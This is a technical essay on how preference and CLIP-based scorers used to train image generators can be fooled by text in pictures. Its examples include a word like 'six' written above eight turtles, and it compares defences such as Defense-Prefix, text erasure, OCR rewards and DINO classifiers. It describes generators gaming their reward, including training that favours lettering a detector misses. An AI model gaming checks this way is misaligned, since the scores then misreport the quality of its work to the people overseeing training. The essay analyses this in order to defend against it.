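The scorer may have learned from the votes to rate detailed pictures higher. Arena analysed over 4 million prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images. That could help explain the drift towards photographs, but it doesn't show that voters preferred them. Voters compare two pictures for the same prompt, so the scorer would have to apply what it learned from requests for photographs to requests for illustrations.

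A scorer that gives higher scores to detailed images could also lead the model to add text, even if the letters themselves don't affect the score. Preference training tended to add generic decoration to the pictures, and busy scenes contain more labels, menus and packaging. FLUX.2-dev already has trouble with such objects, and its developer warns in instructions for rewriting prompts that signs, labels and screens will contain gibberish unless the prompt supplies the words. I find this the most plausible explanation for the napkin, because it requires only more detail and a known weakness of the original model. Counting the objects that normally carry text in images from before and after training would help test it.

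The scorer may also have learned to reward text directly. Text rendering is one of Arena's prompt categories, and people who request posters, logos or packaging presumably prefer images with readable words. The scorer could then also give higher scores to text in pictures that don't need it. But the votes should favour readable words over gibberish, so this explanation is more plausible if the scorer can't tell them apart.

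The pictures generated during training may often have contained no legible lettering to reward. They were 512 × 512 pixels and made in ten steps, whereas the test pictures were 1,024 × 1,024 and took 50 steps. Small letters in the training pictures therefore had only a quarter as many pixels and fewer steps in which to form. If all 24 pictures for a prompt had illegible lettering, the reward would do little to improve it. Repeating the training at full resolution would show how much this matters.

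Training may also have damaged the generator more generally. Hong and colleagues found distorted objects with every reward they tried, and small errors in shape easily spoil letters. Even DeQA, a scorer designed to measure image quality, gave a higher score to the picture without visible faults in only 104 of their 202 test pairs. The damage to Ideogram 4's lettering also fits this explanation. But general damage explains misspelled signs more easily than it explains writing on a napkin that could have been blank.

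Preference training doesn't always make lettering worse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, specialists trained for PickScore scored higher at rendering requested text than the models they came from, rising from 0.529 to 0.629 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.588 to 0.678 for FLUX.1-dev. The outcome may depend on the original generator, the length of training and the other rewards.

Using Qwen3.6-27B for both the Arena scorer and the text detector could also have hidden part of the problem. If that model overlooks some kinds of malformed lettering, the scorer won't penalise them and the detector won't veto them, so the generator can produce more of them. The PickScore runs avoid this overlap because PickScore uses CLIP. Measuring unwanted text in both sets of runs with a separate text reader would show whether the shared model made a difference, but the paper doesn't report how often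 such text appeared in either set.

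## Can a scorer resist misleading text and still judge text that was requested?

A scorer could resist misleading text and still judge requested text if it checked the writing and the rest of the picture separately. Searches found no study that tests such a scorer on misleading text while a generator trains against the scorer, so the evidence covers only parts of the solution.

For the prompt "a shop sign reading OPEN", a scorer has to read the sign, but for "six turtles", it has to give no credit for the written word "six". Turning reading on or off for each prompt wouldn't be enough, because for "six turtles under a shop sign reading OPEN", the scorer has to read the sign and still give no credit for a written "six".

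### What do repairs to CLIP cost?

Two early repairs, both from 2022, change the vectors that CLIP produces. Materzyńska and colleagues added a linear layer that separates how a word is spelled from what a picture shows. Ilharco and colleagues, in a method called PAINT, trained a copy of the image encoder on pictures with misleading words, then averaged its weights with the original ones to preserve the encoder's other abilities. With the setting used in the comparison below, the formula is:

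θ = 0.65 × θ(original) + 0.35 × θ(retrained)

Defense-Prefix, from Azuma and Matsui, leaves both encoders unchanged. It inserts a learned vector into the text just before the class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] dog". Training adjusts only that vector, using a loss with two parts:

L = L(defence) + 3 × L(identity)

The defence part of the training loss falls when CLIP correctly classifies a picture with a wrong word written on it. The identity part falls when adding the prefix leaves CLIP's probabilities for the clean picture unchanged. Without the identity part, accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to 55.4%.

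To test the prefix, Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100, which contains 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories. Each object has a tag with the name of a different object. For example, a frisbee is labelled "pen". The table gives their results for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The digital column is an average over ten sets of pictures with added text, and the last column is an average over RTA-100 and two smaller sets of photographs.

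| Repair | Ordinary pictures | Digital text | RTA-100 | Three photograph sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Linear layer (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 49.5% | 37.4% | 57.6% | 63.6% |
| Weight averaging (PAINT) | 59.6% | 49.9% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 58.0% | 64.5% |

The linear layer lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12 points, and on photographs of food accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.0%. Weight averaging was the best defence against digital text but helped less with real tags. The prefix lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than a point, but it classified only four more of the 1,000 photographs in RTA-100 correctly than the linear layer did. Azuma and Matsui trained the PAINT model in this comparison themselves, so its developers might have got better results.

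The prefix's average gain of 17.7 points in the last column also overstates its effect on RTA-100, where it gained 10.8 points. The average weights all three sets equally, although the other two have only 171 and 110 photographs. Some of the gain didn't require defence training, since a prefix trained with only the identity part raised the same average from 46.8% to 51.2%.

### Would a repaired CLIP work as a scorer?

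Azuma and Matsui report no CLIPScores or preference scores. In the closest tests, the VQGAN+CLIP experiments described earlier, the linear layer kept letters out of the pictures, but the prefix left nonsense strings in them.

A repair that works for classification could still distort a score. A classifier compares several texts with one picture, while an image scorer usually compares several pictures with one text. Suppose the prefix adds the same vector d to the text vector w of every class name. Ignoring a small correction for length, the cosine with a picture's vector v becomes:

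cos(w + d, v) ≈ cos(w, v) + d·v

The added term, d·v, is the same for every class name, so CLIP's probabilities for that picture don't change and the identity part of the loss stays at zero. But d·v can differ between pictures. If two turtle pictures have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28, and the prefix lowers the first by 0.03 without changing the second, their CLIPScores go from 0.75 and 0.70 to 0.675 and 0.70. Their ranking reverses, although neither picture's classification changes. A prefix for a scorer would need an additional loss that preserves the order of clean pictures.

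An evaluator can choose where to put the prefix in a prompt, which could be an advantage over repairing the image encoder. In "six turtles under a shop sign reading OPEN", the evaluator could put it before "turtles" and leave it out before "OPEN". However, Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix on the names of objects, so it might not work with a number such as "six". They also trained it for particular CLIP models, so PickScore or HPSv2 would probably need a new prefix.

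PickScore and HPSv2 both start from ViT-H/14, one of the encoders Liu and colleagues used when they retested Defense-Prefix in 2026. The LAION-2B version of ViT-H/14 classified 53.4% of the RTA-100 photographs correctly with no defense and 63.5% with Defense-Prefix. Their own method, which suppresses the attention heads that carry information about lettering, raised accuracy to 76.2%, but the encoder still labeled 14.4% of the photographs with the written word. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 83% with either defense.

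The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven larger vision-language models. The average improvement on questions about pictures with misleading text ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, though they call these gains substantial. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, rose from 70.1% to 71.7%. Suppressing heads may therefore do little for scorers built on such models.

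Repairs that suppress reading also make a scorer worse at checking whether a sign shows the requested words. Hufe and colleagues advise against using *Dyslexify*, their repair of this kind, in applications that benefit from text recognition. Removing pictures with text from CLIP's training data has a similar drawback.

### Can one model learn when to read?

A model that receives the question along with the picture could read the sign when the question is about the sign and ignore writing when the question is about turtles. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) built an image encoder that works this way in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*. They started with Google's SigLIP 2 and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to create 16.4 million training examples from questions and answers about ImageNet pictures. Training moves the picture's vector towards the vector of the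 correct answer, so the same picture can have different vectors for different questions.

The encoder became much better at reading but only slightly better at ignoring words. On pictures with the name of a different class written on them, its accuracy at identifying the word rose from 10.5% to 39.0%. When the instruction was "Ignoring text, what is the object?", its accuracy at identifying the object rose from 48.3% to 51.5%. The text was in the middle of the picture, so it may have caused some of the remaining errors by covering the object.

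An accuracy of 39% is too low for judging shop signs, and Mao and colleagues didn't test the encoder as a scorer. The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, a version of the encoder was 49.3% accurate with no instruction and 68.2% accurate with "Classify the main object."

*SCAM* reports that larger language models generally improved both reading and resistance to misleading text. This is better evidence that a judge can read well without becoming easier to mislead, although warnings in the judge's instructions have done little so far.

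### What if a program erases the text first?

A program could detect text in an image and blur or paint over it before scoring, which would prevent any words it detects from influencing the score. As described earlier, researchers have covered or blurred text to choose training data and to protect CLIP when it is used as a classifier. I found no pipeline for training image generators that erases text before scoring, though one may exist.

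The protection depends on the text detector, and a model that reads text well may not be good at finding it. In *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026), specialised text recognisers scored between 89% and 97% on standard tests, but those tests use pictures already cropped to a single word, so the recognisers don't have to find the text. Small, faint or malformed letters in a generated picture could be harder to detect, as small print may have been in Apple's experiment with blurred training pictures.

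A small miss rate could still matter during training. Suppose all 24 pictures for a prompt contain the word "six", and the detector finds it in each one with a probability of 95%. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the word in at least one picture is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

If the word raises the score, that picture has an advantage over the others. Training would then reinforce whatever made its lettering hard to detect, such as a pale colour or an unusual font. Over time, the detector could miss far more than 5% of the words.

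Erasing text can also remove details needed for scoring. A patch over a word on a turtle's shell may hide enough of the turtle to change the count. The patch itself may also change the score, as black borders did for some judges. The most serious loss is the requested text, because a correct sign and a misspelled one both become blank. The requested words therefore need a separate check on the original picture.

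### How would a separate score for requested text work?

For its Ideogram 4 runs, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* used an OCR reward, named after optical character recognition, the general term for software that reads text in images. It takes four steps:

1. Before training, a program extracts the phrases that each prompt explicitly asks the picture to include.
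2. During training, a vision-language model transcribes all visible text in the picture without receiving the prompt.
3. A program compares each requested phrase with the transcription and gives it a score.
4. The reward is the average score over the requested phrases.

The score for one phrase is:

0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall

"Exact" is 1 if the phrase appears unchanged anywhere in the transcription and 0 otherwise. "Partial" measures how similar the two strings are, and "recall" is the share of the phrase's words that appear in the transcription. Withholding the prompt is a sensible precaution, because a model given a prompt that asks for "OPEN" might transcribe a few smudged letters as that word.

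Suppose the prompt asks for "OPEN" and the sign reads "OPEN DAILY". The phrase appears unchanged and its only word is present, so the exact and recall parts give the full 0.7. The paper doesn't define the similarity measure for the remaining 0.3, so the table shows two possibilities. Both divide twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in the two strings. One compares "OPEN" with the whole transcription, and the other with only the best-matching part.

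| Text in the picture, when the prompt asks for "OPEN" | Score using the whole transcription | Score using the best-matching part |
|---|---|---|
| "OPEN" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "OPEN DAILY" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "REOPENED" | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "OPEM" | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Extra writing doesn't lower the exact or recall parts of the score, and it doesn't lower the similarity part either if that measure uses the best-matching stretch of the transcription. If the measure uses the whole transcription, a correct "OPEN" surrounded by a page of unrelated words still earns at least 0.7. "REOPENED" also gets a high score because it contains the letters of "OPEN" in order.

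The OCR reward solves the shop-sign problem, but it doesn't apply to prompts that request no text, so the word "six" above eight turtles has no effect on it. The preference scorer and the two checklists still score that picture, and the word could influence any of them.

The text penalty in *WeLM-Image* covers part of that gap, but it doesn't help with "six turtles under a shop sign reading OPEN", because that prompt requests text. A narrower penalty could apply only to prompt words that the generator wasn't asked to write, such as "six" and "turtles" here. *StepX-OPD* counted words of roughly this kind in generated pictures. The penalty would also have to catch near-spellings such as "sixx ttutttas".

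Any such system also has to identify the requested text correctly, which is easy when the prompt puts the words in quotation marks and harder when it asks for a film poster. The paper doesn't report a human check of its extracted phrases. In a check of a different automatic label, which records whether a prompt is strict, people agreed with the label on 89.5% of 400 prompts, so errors in labelling requested text could plausibly affect many prompts too.

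A transcription also leaves out how the words look. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, found that 15 vision-language models read text almost perfectly but were poor at recognising font styles. If a prompt asks for "OPEN" in italics, the OCR reward gives upright letters the same score as italic ones. It may also give full marks to ugly but legible letters.

The experiment doesn't show how much the OCR reward helped, because the researchers used it in every run they report for Ideogram 4. They had also filtered the training prompts to favour visual descriptions over requests for logos, slides or text overlays, so the reward may have applied to fewer prompts.

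### Do scorers trained without captions avoid the problem?

DINO is a family of image encoders that learn from pictures without captions, so their training doesn't directly teach them to associate the written word "turtle" with real turtles. They could still respond to the shapes of letters. They also can't compare a picture with a written prompt, so a scorer based on DINO needs example pictures instead.

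Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used DINO to train Stable Diffusion 3. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference pictures for each prompt. The researchers kept DINOv2 fixed and added a small classifier that learned to distinguish the reference pictures from those made by Stable Diffusion 3. The generator then learned to make pictures that the classifier took for references, while the classifier continued to learn from the new pictures. The reward was:

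R = 0.7 × h(whole picture) + 0.3 × average of h(patch)

Here h is the classifier's output, first for DINO's vector for the whole picture and then for a random selection of the picture's patches. Stray text could lower this reward if it were common in the generated pictures but rare in the references, because the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of a generated picture. But if the references also contained stray text, the generator could learn to copy it.

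Mao and colleagues also applied the idea to PickScore. Whenever the generated pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures, they retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to favour the references. This could correct PickScore's response to writing in images after the generator had begun to exploit it. For prompts that asked for text in the picture, they combined OCR accuracy with the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and a reference picture.

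Twelve experts compared the results with the original Stable Diffusion 3 and with versions trained by Flow-GRPO, a similar method that keeps its reward fixed. Each comparison used 100 prompts, with three experts per prompt.

| Reward used with the new method | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained when needed | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 70.0% for quality |
| PickScore, retrained when needed | Original model | 72.6% for aesthetics |
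| OCR and similarity to a reference | Flow-GRPO with OCR | 85.3% for aesthetics |
| DINO classifier | Original model | 72.4% for aesthetics |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO with similarity to references in DINO | 66.3% for quality |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 93.5% for quality |

These are good results for the look of the pictures, but none of the comparisons tests how the reward changes when someone adds misleading text, such as the word "six" on a picture of eight turtles. The closest measurement is OCR accuracy on prompts that request text, which rose from 0.59 to 0.69 with the DINO reward. This suggests a caption-free scorer can help a generator write what a prompt requests, probably because the references contained better lettering.

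The DINO classifier also receives no prompt, so it could give a convincing picture of eight turtles the same reward as a convincing picture of six. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, still rose from 0.61 to 0.69. But the reward doesn't directly measure whether a picture shows the requested number of objects, so this method would need a separate check against the prompt.

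Retraining the scorer doesn't guarantee that it will prevent reward hacking. Even with updates, PickScore led to lower image quality than the original model. Mao and colleagues treat an average score above that of the reference images as a warning of reward hacking, yet they report that the generated images' average stayed above it throughout training.

### How do the options compare?

The options address different failures, and several have been tested only on classification. In the table, "training pressure" means that training a generator or automatically adjusting a picture rewarded exploiting weaknesses in the scorer.

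| Option | What it can block | What it loses or misses | Tested under training pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to CLIP's image vectors | Part of the influence of any written word | Some ability to read requested text | Linear layer only, with VQGAN+CLIP |
| Defense-Prefix | Part of the influence of words that name objects | May change the ranking of clean pictures | A few VQGAN+CLIP pictures, which still contained nonsense strings |
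| Encoder that receives a question | A small part of the influence of written words | Reads too poorly to check signs | No |
| Erasing text | Any words the detector finds | Requested text and anything under the patches | No |
| OCR reward | Missing or misspelled requested words | Unrequested words | Yes, but with no comparison run without it |
| Garbled-text veto | Preference rewards for malformed writing | Neatly printed words from the prompt | Yes, together with a detector for photographic style |
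| DINO classifier | Possibly writing that is rare in the references | The match between picture and prompt | Yes, but not for misleading text |

Erasing text and the OCR reward complement each other, because erasing keeps writing out of the judgment of the picture and the reward checks the requested words. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles under a shop sign reading OPEN", and the judge would accept a written "six" as evidence of the number. A program first erases the text, and the judge then answers four questions about the picture: whether there are turtles, whether there are six, whether there is a shop sign, and whether the turtles are under it. The OCR reward, using the best-matching part, scores the original picture for the word "OPEN".

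| Picture | Four questions, text erased | Requested text | Total | Total without erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six turtles, sign reads "OPEN" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Eight turtles, sign reads "OPEN" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Eight turtles, sign reads "OPEN", "six" written above | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Six turtles, blank sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Erasing the word "six" keeps it from adding to the total, and the blank sign still loses a full point. If the detector misses the word, the picture of eight turtles scores 2.00 and ties with the correct one. A penalty for unrequested prompt words would break that tie only if the transcribing model could read the word the detector missed.
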